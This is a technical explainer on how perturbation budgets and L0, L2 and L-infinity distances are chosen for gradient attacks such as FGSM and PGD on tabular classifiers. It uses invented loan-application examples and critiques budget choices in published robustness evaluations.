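# Perturbation budgets and distance norms for gradient attacks on tabular data

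## What a perturbation budget is and what it is for

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine learning model give the wrong answer, and an adversarial attack is a procedure for finding one. In tabular data, each row is a record, such as a loan application or a network connection, and each column is a feature, so an attack changes a record's values in some of the columns. Models trained on such tables score credit, flag fraud and detect intrusions, which gives people a motive to fool them.

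A perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change that an attack may make to a record, measured by a stated distance or cost. Researchers set a budget because an attacker who could write anything into a record would always succeed, and the success would mean little. For example, a model that approves a good borrower's application would also approve a bad borrower's application that had been made identical to it. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 53 studies, gives the common definition, which comes from image research. For a classifier f and a record x whose true class is y, an altered record x′ is adversarial if ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y, where ‖·‖_p stands for a distance. The definition doesn't specify which distance to use, in what units, or how large ε should be.

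### A loan applicant and three distances

Take an invented loan applicant. None of the figures in the table comes from real data.

| Feature (invented) | Values in the training data | Standard deviation | Coding | This applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 to 1,000,000 dollars | 60,000 dollars | one column, scaled | 50,000 → 0.05 |
| Open accounts | whole numbers, 0 to 40 | 5 | one column, scaled | 10 → 0.25 |
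| Loan term | 36 or 60 months | – | one column, 0 or 1 | 36 → 0 |
| Home ownership | rent, mortgage, own, other | – | four columns, one-hot | rent → 1, 0, 0, 0 |

Dollars and accounts are different units, so an analyst usually rescales the columns first. Min-max scaling subtracts a feature's minimum and divides by its range R_i, the maximum minus the minimum in the training data. An income of 50,000 dollars becomes (50,000 − 0) / 1,000,000 = 0.05. One-hot encoding represents a categorical feature as a row of 0s with a 1 at the chosen category. The network's input for this applicant is then seven numbers. Suppose the applicant will fail to repay, the network correctly rejects the application, and the attacker wants it approved.

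Now let an attack add 75,000 dollars of income and four open accounts. The scaled changes are 0.075 and 0.1, and the three usual distances give three different readings:

- The L0 count is the number of features changed, whatever the size of the changes: 2.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes: √(0.075² + 0.1²) = 0.125.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest change made to any single feature: 0.1.

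Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, defined the same three distances for images and reported them on a scale from 0 to 1, so turning one grey pixel from fully off to fully on counts as a change of 1. Pixels already share a range, but in a table the analyst creates one by dividing each column by its own R_i.

### How a gradient attack works

A neural network is trained to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the prediction is wrong. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights to adjust them so that the loss falls. A gradient attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input record to adjust the record so that the loss rises. This gradient has one entry per column, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that column's value increases. To compute it, the attacker needs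 the network itself (the white-box setting) or a substitute model similar enough that records that fool it also fool the network.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x J)

where J is the loss. For small changes the loss grows by roughly the sum, over all columns, of the gradient entry times the change. If each column may move by at most ε, that sum is largest when every column moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient entry, so only the signs matter. Under an L2 bound the best step runs along the gradient itself, as the derivation in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) sets out. With gradient entries of 3 for income, 4 for open accounts and zero elsewhere, an L-infinity step of 0.1 adds 0.1 to both scaled columns,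 while an L2 step of 0.1 adds 0.06 and 0.08.

Networks are not linear, so one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which became the standard attack after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied it at length, takes many short steps of size α. After each step a projection Π moves the record, if it has left the permitted region, to the nearest point inside:

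x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇_x L) )

where L is again the loss. For an L-infinity budget the projection cuts each column's total change back to ε. For an L2 budget it shrinks the whole change by one common factor. A total change of 0.3 in income and 0.4 in accounts has an L2 length of 0.5, so an L2 budget of 0.25 halves it to 0.15 and 0.2, whereas an L-infinity budget of 0.25 cuts both entries to 0.25. The version in the software library *Torchattacks* (2020) also starts from a random point, with uniform noise between −ε and ε in every column, so that the search does not always set out in the same direction.

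Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no method relying on gradients alone would do much better. If they are right, the result of an evaluation depends mostly on the budget rather than the search. The budget is the set of allowed changes, which in their words "formalizes the manipulative power of the adversary". It also determines what a network learns from adversarial training, which fits the network to the worst altered records that the attack can find within that set.

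That evidence comes from images. On tables, the plain attack can produce impossible records, a problem that images do not have. One sign step of 0.02 on the invented applicant, with every gradient entry pointing away from the current category and term, produces a record with 10.8 open accounts, a term of 36.48 months and a home that is 98% rented and 2% mortgaged. All of these values violate domain constraints, the rules a record must obey to be possible. Dyrmishi and colleagues sort these constraints into features that the attacker cannot change (a date of birth), rules about types and ranges (whole accounts, one category at a time), and dependencies between columns. In the Lending Club loan data, for example, the monthly instalment is calculated from the amount, the interest rate and the term, so a new term with the old instalment describes a loan that cannot exist.

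Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, measured the damage. Plain PGD fooled their neural network on 22.2% of the Lending Club records and on 100% of the records in CTU-13, a dataset of botnet traffic, but not one of the altered records satisfied the constraints. Handing PGD's output to a mathematical solver for correction did not help: the corrected records no longer fooled the network, or the solver found no solution within the budget. Their own attack, C-PGD, builds the rules into the search. It subtracts from the loss a penalty that is zero for a valid record and grows with the violation. For the rules that a term must be 36 or 60 months and that open accounts may not exceed total accounts, the penalty is

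min(|term − 36|, |term − 60|) + max(0, open − total)

so a 44-month term with 12 open accounts out of 10 scores 8 + 2 = 10. A repair step then resets values that the gradient cannot correct. C-PGD succeeded on 9.85% of the Lending Club records and on none of the botnet records. A slower search by the same researchers, which uses no gradients, reached 97.48% and 100%. A gradient attack can therefore fail although the budget contains plenty of valid adversarial records.

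### Scoring the attack

Suppose a network classifies 180 of 200 test records correctly, and an attack on those 180 makes it misclassify 90. The attack success rate is the share of attacked records for which the attack finds a permitted change that causes a misclassification, here 90/180 = 50%. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked records still classified correctly after the attack, also 90/180 = 50%. A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack or a weaker model. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that the two rates sum to 100% only if the attack starts from correctly classified records. An evaluator who keeps the 20 original errors in the denominator would report a robust accuracy of 90/200 = 45%.

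An evaluation also needs a rule for invalid records, meaning those that break the data's constraints. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) counts an altered record as a success only if it obeys the constraints, is misclassified and lies within ε. It counts every invalid record as correctly classified. Under that rule, robust accuracy against plain PGD on the Lending Club data would equal ordinary accuracy. AURORA, the tool presented in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026), however, has no hard cut-off for distance. A success keeps its full weight up to a threshold computed from the dataset and loses weight beyond it. At one and a half times the threshold, it counts for 0.55.

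### Three jobs for one number

Researchers defend a choice of ε on three grounds. First, the change should not alter the record's true class, because a model makes no error when its prediction changes to match a new true class. Second, a loan officer or an automated data check should not detect the change. Third, attackers have limited means, so an evaluation should exclude changes that nobody could carry out or afford.

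These requirements can conflict outside tabular data as well. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) separates attackers who must make an indistinguishable change from those who need only preserve the content, those who need only avoid suspicion, and those under no constraint on the input. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match past a copyright filter has to keep the match watchable, but viewers will put up with obvious cropping. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which is conspicuous but easy and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would strictly need indistinguishable changes and found no compelling case.

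For photographs, however, there was a reasonable argument that a single small distance limit could both preserve the true class and keep the change invisible. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard any difference below 1/255 of the range. If every pixel changes by less than the sensor can record, the class should stay the same and no viewer will see a difference. In their best-known demonstration, ε was 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in the image encoding as their network received it. The attacker's effort hardly mattered, because every pixel in a digital file is equally easy to alter.

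The argument depends on ε being very small. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 on handwritten digits, arguing that each pixel is essentially ink or no ink and that people can still read the altered digits. This defense relies on the true class staying the same rather than on the change being invisible. Closeness in pixel values also doesn't match human vision well in general. Gilmer and colleagues observe that shifting an image by one pixel looks subtle to a person but is a large change in any such norm for most images. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) adds that two images from different categories may be very close together.

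The argument from sensor precision does not give a common ε for a table, because precision differs between columns. The smallest recordable change in the invented applicant's income is one dollar, or 0.000001 after scaling. The smallest change in open accounts is one account, or 0.025, and the smallest change in loan term is the full distance from 0 to 1. A budget smaller than the smallest recordable change in every column would allow no change.

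Tables also have few columns. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that in a linear model the effect of an L-infinity change grows with ε times the number of inputs, so many invisible changes add up to a large effect. A photograph has tens of thousands of inputs or more, while the loan application has seven. An attack on the application will often have to change single columns a lot, which may be part of why tabular budgets look so large. Simonetto and colleagues set an L2 bound of 0.5 in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) also uses 0.5 for the attack, with 0.3 for the defence. It assumes that an attacker has at least the defender's budget, but this doesn't determine how large either budget should be.

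The same distance can mean different things depending on the column and on whether the world changes along with the record. Raising the applicant's stated income from 50,000 to 90,000 dollars is a scaled change of 0.04. If the new figure is a lie, the applicant's ability to repay and the true class are unchanged. If the applicant has found a better job, the same change may turn a bad risk into a good one, and a model that now approves the loan is right. Dyrmishi and colleagues give a similar case in the other direction, where a switch from "employed" to "unemployed" has an L0 count of only 1 but the resulting rejection is probably deserved. Switching the loan term from 36 to 60 months is the largest change its column allows, yet the applicant can make it by ticking a different box on a form that offers both options.

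A small change to a record can still be noticeable. For example, a false income may be close to the true one but contradict the applicant's declared expenses. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) compares a photograph of a koala with a diabetes record, both altered by FGSM. The photograph looks unchanged, but a reader can spot the new values in the record at once. The paper lists seven properties of an unnoticed change: it stays close to the original, alters few features, fits the data's distribution, limits changes to features that vary little, leaves immutable features alone, uses feasible values, and keeps related features consistent. An L2 or L-infinity bound directly limits the distance from the original but guarantees none of the other six properties. Consistent with this, *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial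 Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) finds that FGSM visibly shifts the distribution of Adult, a widely used tabular dataset. Simonetto and colleagues note that nobody had checked the competing definitions of imperceptibility for tables against human judgement, and they chose L2 because it was the most established norm. Using an established norm makes papers easier to compare, but it is weak evidence that a loan officer would miss the change.

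Effort is the least closely related to distance. Falsely adding 40,000 dollars to a stated income takes almost no effort if the lender trusts the form, but requires forged payslips if it does not. Actually earning that much more might take years. Gilmer and colleagues note that even a faulty malware detector can be useful when the features it relies on are hard for the attacker to change. Min-max scaling uses only a feature's range in the training data, so the scaled distance does not measure this difficulty. This is the main reason some researchers would state the budget as a cost to the attacker.

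## What an L2 or L-infinity bound permits after min-max scaling

To judge a budget such as 0.5 or 0.1, a reader has to convert it from scaled units back into dollars and accounts. Min-max scaling divides every change by the feature's range, so when an attack changes a raw value by Δx_i, the scaled value changes by

Δz_i = Δx_i / R_i

A scaled change of 0.1 is therefore a tenth of the feature's range. An L-infinity budget of ε lets an attack change every feature by up to ε·R_i at the same time. An L2 budget requires

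(Δx_1/R_1)² + (Δx_2/R_2)² + … + (Δx_d/R_d)² ≤ ε²

for a record with d columns. One feature can move by the full ε·R_i only if the attack leaves all the others alone. If k features take equal scaled changes, each can move by ε·R_i/√k.

The table applies this to the invented loan data, where income has a range of 1,000,000 dollars and open accounts a range of 40. Three of the budgets come from published work. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto and colleagues, 2024) used an L2 budget of 0.5. Its first version, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), used 4/255 for adversarial training. The 2021 framework by Simonetto and colleagues used 0.2 for the Lending Club loans.

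| Budget | Income alone | Accounts alone | Both, with equal scaled changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.5 | 500,000 dollars | 20 | 354,000 dollars and 14 accounts |
| L2, 0.2 | 200,000 dollars | 8 | 141,000 dollars and 5 accounts |
| L-infinity, 0.1 | 100,000 dollars | 4 | 100,000 dollars and 4 accounts |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 15,686 dollars | 0 | 15,686 dollars and 0 accounts |

If an attack uses an L2 budget of 0.5 entirely on income, which has a range of 1,000,000 dollars, it can raise the applicant's reported income from 50,000 to 550,000 dollars. A budget of 4/255 is four brightness levels in an 8-bit image, but for the number of accounts, which has a range of 40, it allows a change of only 0.63, less than the smallest possible change of one account.

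Because the L2 norm squares each change, small changes use little of the budget. Adding 40,000 dollars of income is a scaled change of 0.04, which takes 0.0016 out of a squared budget of 0.25. The attack can then still add 19 accounts, compared with 20 if it left income unchanged. Adding 300,000 dollars leaves room for 16 accounts. An L2 budget of this size mainly rules out making several large changes at once.

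Besides limiting the distance, Simonetto and colleagues keep each feature between its smallest and largest values in the training data. The changes that a given ε allows therefore depend on an applicant's starting values. Under an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the applicant's income could rise by 100,000 dollars but fall by only 50,000, because it would then reach zero. Similarly, someone with 38 open accounts could add only two.

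### Scaling is a choice of weights

A weighted norm multiplies each feature's change by a weight before combining the changes. Substituting Δx_i/R_i into the L2 norm gives

‖Δz‖₂ = √( Σ (w_i · Δx_i)² ), with w_i = 1/R_i

and the L-infinity norm becomes the largest w_i·|Δx_i| in the same way. A plain norm on scaled features is thus a weighted norm on raw features. In the loan data a dollar has a weight of 0.000001 and an account has a weight of 0.025, so one extra account uses as much of the budget as 25,000 extra dollars. This exchange rate comes only from the highest income and the largest number of accounts in the training data.

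Leaving the data unscaled doesn't solve this problem, because it sets every weight to 1. With income in dollars, an L2 budget of 0.5 would then permit 50 cents of extra income but no extra accounts. Recording income in cents would cut the permitted change to half a cent. Min-max scaling removes this dependence on units because a feature's range changes along with its values. That is a good reason to scale, but it doesn't make the resulting weights correct.

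Other reasonable ways of preparing the same data give different weights. Suppose the analyst takes the base-10 logarithm of income plus one dollar before scaling, as is common with skewed columns. The logarithm runs from 0 to 6, so an L-infinity budget of 0.1 permits a change of 0.6, which multiplies income by about four. The applicant on 50,000 dollars could claim about 199,000, and someone on 10,000 could claim about 40,000. Without the logarithm, both could add 100,000. If a paper reports only "L-infinity, ε = 0.1", readers cannot tell which of these two budgets it used.

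Researchers who weight features by importance or by cost replace one set of weights with another, although this is sometimes described as adding weights to an unweighted distance.

### How one record can loosen the budget for everyone

The range of a column depends only on its smallest and largest values. Suppose one applicant earns 1,000,000 dollars, the next highest income is 250,000, and the lowest is 0. Without the top record, an L-infinity budget of 0.1 would let each applicant's income change by up to 25,000 dollars instead of 100,000.

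Suppose a clerk typed an extra zero and turned the 1,000,000-dollar income into 10,000,000. The L-infinity budget of 0.1 now permits a change of 1,000,000 dollars, and an L2 budget of 0.5 permits 5,000,000. Changing the number of accounts by one uses as much budget as changing income by 250,000 dollars. Ordinary applicants' incomes still have a standard deviation of about 60,000 dollars, so they now occupy a tiny part of the scale. Under the L-infinity budget, an attack can give almost any applicant almost any other applicant's income.

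A check on feature boundaries would not catch this if it used the same extremes. For the Lending Club data, Simonetto and colleagues set each feature's boundaries to its extreme values in the training set. If those values also define the range used for scaling, a single typing error widens both the distance budget and the permitted interval.

Genuine extremes cause the same problem, which tends to grow with the size of the dataset because adding records can widen a column's range but never narrow it. Simonetto and colleagues train on about 915,000 Lending Club loans. Computing the ranges from a random tenth of those loans would make each column's range the same or narrower, so the same ε would give the same or a smaller budget in dollars.

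To reduce this effect, an analyst can simply cap each column at, say, its 99th percentile before computing the range, or divide by the standard deviation instead, which one extreme value moves much less in a large table. Both methods also change the relative scales of the features, so a budget of 0.5 permits different perturbations before and after the change.

### The steepest step under each norm

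The norm and the scaling also determine which features a gradient attack changes first. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the scaled record and δ for the change, so that a small change raises the loss by about g·δ = Σ g_i·δ_i. Under an L-infinity bound, the best step is the one that FGSM takes, and it raises the loss in proportion to the sum of the gradient entries' sizes:

δ = ε · sign(g), rise = ε · Σ|g_i|

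Under an L2 bound the columns compete for one budget. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that g·δ is at most ‖g‖₂·‖δ‖₂, with equality only when δ points in the same direction as g. The best step is therefore

δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂, rise = ε · ‖g‖₂

If the loss gradient is 3 for income and 4 for accounts, an L-infinity step with a budget of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.7, and an L2 step with the same budget raises it by 0.5.

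The notation in published attacks can hide this difference. In their 2021 framework, Simonetto and colleagues measure distance in L2 but write the update with a sign function. They explain in their 2023 paper that for L2 this function returns the gradient divided by its length, with the entries for immutable features masked out. A programmer who used literal signs and then shrank the step to fit the L2 bound would change every column by the same amount and could lose most of the attack's strength. For example, if one of 28 columns has a gradient entry of 10 and the other 27 have entries of 0.1, the equal-sized step raises the loss only 24% as much as the best L2 step.

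Rescaling a feature changes its gradient as well as its budget. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the scaled value is R_i times the gradient with respect to the raw value, because one scaled unit covers R_i raw units. Converting the best steps back to raw units gives:

- L-infinity: Δx_i = ε · R_i · sign(g_i)
- L2: Δx_i is proportional to R_i² times the raw gradient

Under an L-infinity bound, doubling a feature's range doubles its step in original units. Under an L2 bound, it quadruples that step relative to the other features' steps, because with a wider range the same change uses less of the budget and the scaled feature has a larger gradient.

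The next table shows this for one fixed model. When an analyst multiplies the range of income by ten, the scaled incomes become ten times smaller, but multiplying the network's first-layer weights on income by ten keeps the decision on every application the same. The raw gradients are therefore 0.000003 per dollar and 0.1 per account in all three rows, and the budget is always 0.1.

| Income range | L-infinity step | L2 step | Rise in loss, L-infinity | Rise in loss, L2 |
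|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 dollars | 25,000 dollars, 4 accounts | 4,600 dollars, 3.9 accounts | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 1,000,000 dollars | 100,000 dollars, 4 accounts | 60,000 dollars, 3.2 accounts | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 10,000,000 dollars | 1,000,000 dollars, 4 accounts | 991,000 dollars, 0.5 accounts | 3.40 | 3.03 |

The L2 attack works almost entirely through accounts with the narrow range, and almost entirely through income with the typing error in the data. The same model also appears about seven times as sensitive to an L2 attack in the bottom row as in the top row. An analyst would normally retrain the network after rescaling, which would give a slightly different model and somewhat different figures. But part of any measured difference in robustness between two preparations of a dataset may come from the ranges alone.

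### The number of columns

The loan application has seven columns, but real tables are often much wider. The Lending Club data used by Simonetto and colleagues has 47 input columns. They treat 19 of these as immutable because the lender controls them, which leaves 28 that an attacker can change. Their botnet data, CTU-13, has 756 columns, of which an attacker can change 432.

If an attack spreads an L2 budget of ε evenly over d columns, each column moves by ε/√d. Under an L-infinity budget of ε, an attack can move every column by ε, which gives the change an L2 norm of ε·√d.

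| Data | Changeable columns | L2 0.5 spread evenly: change per column | L-infinity 0.1 used in full: L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented loan application | 7 | 0.189 | 0.26 |
| Lending Club | 28 | 0.094 | 0.53 |
| CTU-13 | 432 | 0.024 | 2.08 |

These are geometric limits rather than realistic attacks, since one-hot columns cannot all change independently. How the two budgets compare depends on the number of columns. With 25 columns or fewer, every change that fits an L-infinity budget of 0.1 also fits an L2 budget of 0.5, so the best possible L2 attack is at least as strong. With more than 25 columns, each budget permits changes that the other forbids. On CTU-13, the L-infinity budget permits changes up to four times as long as the L2 budget does.

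An L2 budget of 0.5 is tighter on CTU-13 than on the loans only if the attack has to move every column equally, in which case it allows a change of 2.4% of the range per column on CTU-13 and 9.4% on the loans. An attack can also put the whole 0.5 into one column, regardless of how many other columns there are.

If one column has a gradient entry of size c and the rest have zero, the best L2 step raises the loss by 0.5c to first order, regardless of the number of columns. If every column has an entry of size c, the rise is 0.5·c·√d, which is 2.6c for the 28 loan columns and 10.4c for the 432 botnet columns. The attack is then about four times as strong on the wider table, even though each column moves less. With the same gradient, an L-infinity budget of 0.1 gives rises of 2.8c and 43.2c, a fifteenfold difference. Whether extra columns help the attacker therefore depends on how evenly the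 network's sensitivity is spread across them, which a researcher has to measure for each model.

Researchers have handled this inconsistently. In the 2021 framework, Simonetto and colleagues set the L2 budget to 0.2 for the loans and 4 for CTU-13. They note that the largest possible L2 distance between two records with n features scaled from 0 to 1 is √n, which they give as 6.86 for the loans and 27.48 for CTU-13. The budgets are therefore 2.9% and 14.6% of the largest possible distance. A budget of 4 lets an attack move 16 columns from one end of their range to the other, since 4² = 16. If the attack changes only one column, only the domain constraints limit the change.

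They chose the budgets based on how well the attacks worked. On the loan data, their gradient attack stopped improving at about 0.1 and their search attack at about 0.2, and they wanted both to succeed often enough to test defenses properly. On CTU-13, they tried budgets from 0.5 to 8 and got similar results at all of them. This is a sensible way to set up a test of defenses, but it doesn't indicate how much a real attacker could change. They also didn't raise the budget for every wide dataset. For a malware dataset with 24,222 features, of which only 88 were immutable, they kept the 0.2 they had used for the loan data, which is about 0.13% of the range per column if spread evenly.

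By 2024 the budget was 0.5 for both the loans and CTU-13, which is 7.3% of the largest possible distance for the loans and 1.8% for CTU-13. This gave the loan applicant the larger share, whereas an earlier paper by mostly the same researchers had given it to the botnet attacker. Neither paper has a scaling rule that would produce both choices.

### Does one ε mean the same strength on every dataset?

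Using the same ε for every dataset has become common. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* does so on four datasets, and *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks at an L2 radius of 0.4 on five, covering loans, network traffic, medical devices and two water plants. Concluding from such results that one dataset's models are more robust than another's requires assuming that the attacker was equally strong on both. This in turn assumes that scaling makes all features comparable, that equal fractions of a range are equally hard to change, and that the number of columns doesn't matter.

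Min-max scaling makes every column run from 0 to 1, so no column dominates just because someone recorded it in cents. But each column's minimum and maximum set its scale, and most records may fall in a small part of that range. In the invented data, a scaled change of 0.1 is 1.7 standard deviations of income but only 0.8 standard deviations of open accounts. The mismatch can be much larger between datasets, since one may contain heavy-tailed amounts of money and another mostly bounded sensor readings.

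Even within a single table, changes of equal scaled distance can differ in how hard they are to make. The phishing data used by Simonetto and colleagues includes the length of a web address and the site's page rank. Changing either by a tenth of its range covers the same scaled distance, but a phisher can lengthen an address by typing more characters, while the page rank comes from an outside service. A norm also assigns the same distance to an increase and a decrease, so in CTU-13 it is the domain constraints that stop the attacker from reducing the number of connections. CTU-13 has 360 constraints, a dataset of intensive-care patients has 30, the phishing data has 14, and the loan data has 10 relationship constraints. The attacker can make only changes that satisfy both the constraints and the distance bound, so the same bound can leave very different amounts of freedom.

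Unless the network's sensitivity is concentrated in a few columns, a fixed L2 budget tends to favor the attacker on a wider table, and a fixed L-infinity budget favors the attacker even more.

One could try to make the comparison work by relating ε to the size of a typical record, since Nishad and colleagues report the average L2 length of the records in each dataset. The table also gives their attack's success rate on individual records, with the radius at 0.4 and a limit of 300 iterations.

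| Dataset | Features | Average length of a record | 0.4 as a share of that length | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 47 | 2.52 | 16% | 45.2% |
| Network traffic (IDS) | 76 | 2.88 | 14% | 83.8% |
| Medical devices (IoMT) | 45 | 2.25 | 18% | 97.8% |
| Water treatment (SWaT) | 51 | 4.63 | 9% | 91.2% |
| Water distribution (WADI) | 123 | 4.88 | 8% | 25.6% |

Relative to the average record length, the same radius is more than twice as large for medical-device records as for water-distribution records. The other rows don't support using this difference to explain the gap between the 97.8% and 25.6% success rates. The attack succeeds on 91.2% of the water-treatment records, where 0.4 is only 9% of the average length, but on 45.2% of the loans, where it is 16%. The models and constraints also differ, so five success rates can't isolate the effect of the budget.

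The length of a record is also a doubtful standard for judging the size of an attack, because it measures the distance from an imaginary record with zeros in every column. Recoding a feature from "share of the credit limit used" to "share of the credit limit unused" could change the average length a great deal without changing the distance between any possible attack and its starting point.

A common ε does support comparisons within a dataset. Two attacks with the same records, ranges, constraints and budget search the same set of permitted changes, so the one that succeeds more often is the better search at that budget. A common ε also supports comparisons between two models that take the same scaled inputs. The main claims in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* are of this type, because the paper compares several attacks on each model and dataset. Using one preset value for all datasets also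 makes it harder for researchers to pick the budget that makes their method look best on each one.

### The reasons for L2 at 0.5

Simonetto and colleagues give several reasons for choosing L2. Earlier work with a major bank indicated that human operators can stop attacks by checking records manually, so an attack should produce records that don't stand out. Other researchers had proposed ways to measure how much a record stands out, including distances weighted by feature importance and budgets based on the attacker's costs. Nobody had compared those proposals with each other or tested them on people, so Simonetto and colleagues kept to L2, the established norm. They add that L2 suits both numerical and categorical features, and that their attack would also work with other distances.

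Simonetto and colleagues also make the point about mixed features in the 2021 framework, where they describe a convention of using L-infinity for continuous features, L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) for binary ones, and L2 for a combination. In the 2023 version, they call L2 the most relevant distance for categorical features. This argument is weak at a budget of 0.5, because switching a yes/no flag is a scaled change of 1, which exceeds the budget.

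The 2023 version also supports using L2 in these applications by citing an earlier evaluation of text, malware and botnet detection, whose team included several of the same researchers. According to the 2023 paper, that evaluation found that manipulating real objects, such as working malware files, was very resource-intensive, and suggested that attacks on the feature values could be used instead if they obeyed the domain constraints. These findings support testing models with constrained changes to a table, but it is less clear that they support one distance over another. The evaluation also didn't involve people trying to spot altered records.

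The lack of human testing is a fair reason not to adopt a rival measure, but it applies equally to L2. Nobody had shown that loan officers are worse at noticing a change with an L2 length of 0.4 than one of 0.6. Loan officers also usually see only the submitted application and have no original to compare it with.

These reasons concern the type of norm and do not justify a budget of 0.5. A critic could accept L2 for comparability and still object that half the range of a single feature is far too much for income and too little for a flag. Simonetto and colleagues partly address the budget's size by repeating their attack with budgets of 0.25, 1 and 5, so readers can check how much the results depend on ε. But all of these budgets keep the same relative weights between features, so the tests cannot show what would happen if 25,000 dollars and one account no longer counted as equal changes.

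## Categorical, binary and integer features under a numeric distance

Income can change by almost any amount, but many columns can only jump from one permitted value to another. Whether a budget allows any change to such a column depends on the size of its smallest jump. The table gives the scaled size of several changes to the invented loan application.

| Change | L2 norm | L-infinity norm |
|---|---|---|
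| 40,000 dollars more income | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| One more open account | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Loan term from 36 to 60 months | 1 | 1 |
| Rent to mortgage, one-hot | 1.41 | 1 |
| Rent to mortgage, numbered rent 0, mortgage 1, own 2, other 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Rent to mortgage, numbered alphabetically | 1 | 1 |

Flipping a yes/no flag changes it by 1, and so does switching the loan term, which has only two values. Changing a one-hot category turns one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the change has an L2 length of √(1² + 1²) = √2, or about 1.41, and an L-infinity length of 1. These lengths are the same for every pair of categories, however many categories there are.

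An analyst can instead number K categories from 0 to K − 1 and scale the numbers to run from 0 to 1. Neighbouring categories are then 1/(K − 1) apart, and the first and last are 1 apart. The order is arbitrary for home ownership, but it determines which changes fit within an attack's budget. With the first numbering in the table, an L2 budget of 0.5 lets an attack change a tenant's category to "mortgage" (0.33) but not to "own" (0.67). With the alphabetical numbering, the attack can change it to "own" (0.33) but not to "mortgage" (1). Numbering is easier to defend when the categories have a real order, as education levels do, though it still treats adjacent levels as equally far apart.

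A one-unit change in a whole-number feature is a scaled change of 1/R_i, where R_i is the feature's range, so a budget of ε permits it only if the range is at least 1/ε. The range must be at least 2 for a budget of 0.5, 10 for a budget of 0.1, and 64 for a budget of 4/255. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 would prevent any change to a count of past bankruptcies that runs from 0 to 5, while letting income change by 100,000 dollars.

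### One budget for two kinds of column

An L2 budget of 0.5 allows income to change by up to half its range but rules out flipping any binary flag or changing any one-hot category, so the applicant could not select a 60-month loan.

Raising the budget doesn't fix this. The smallest L2 budget that allows a one-hot category change is √2, which also lets income and open accounts both move across their full ranges, since 1² + 1² = 2. The problem is worse under L-infinity, where any budget below 1 rules out all flag flips and a budget of 1 allows any record whose values lie within the ranges. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* describes the same dilemma, in which an attack must either severely restrict category changes or allow disproportionately large changes elsewhere. Its solution is to search in a learned representation of the records instead of the original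 columns.

A gradient attack doesn't get around the limit by passing through fractional values. Moving an amount t from "rent" to "mortgage" changes the record by a distance of t√2, so a budget of 0.5 limits t to about 0.35. The encoded values are then 0.65 for "rent" and 0.35 for "mortgage", and rounding to the largest entry gives "rent" again. The rounded category changes only if t exceeds 0.5, which requires a budget above 0.71, and the rounded record is then 1.41 from the original.

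Simonetto and colleagues call L2 suitable for both kinds of feature, which is true in the sense that it can be computed on both. Whether their budget of 0.5 lets an attack change a category depends on how they encode categories when measuring distance, which the text of *Constrained Adaptive Attack* does not specify. Its appendix describes one-hot encoding the Lending Club data into 47 input features, but its table of datasets lists 28. The same two figures appear in *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark that compares more than 200 tabular models and defences.

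The 28 may be the number of features before one-hot encoding. It also equals 47 minus the 19 immutable columns, but that explanation is less likely because the same table counts all 756 columns of the botnet data, including the immutable ones. The attack can't change any category if the distance uses one-hot columns, but it can change some if the distance uses numbered categories, depending on the numbering. The dataset descriptions in the two papers don't establish which encoding the distance uses, but the released code would.

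The attack cannot change binary flags under either encoding. If Simonetto and colleagues scale the loan term like the other columns, an attack with a budget of 0.5 can never switch it between 36 and 60 months, even though their constraint allows both values.

This also affects their tests with larger budgets. A budget of 1 permits one flag flip, while a budget of 5 permits 25 flips or 12 one-hot category changes. If robust accuracy falls as the budget grows, part of the fall may come from larger numerical changes and part from kinds of change that the smaller budget ruled out, such as category changes.

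### Counting changes

The L0 count avoids the problem by ignoring the size of each change. The evaluator has to count features rather than columns, since changing a one-hot feature alters two columns. The count works well for a table containing only binary flags. Every change there has size 1, so the count equals the squared L2 norm and both rank attacks identically.

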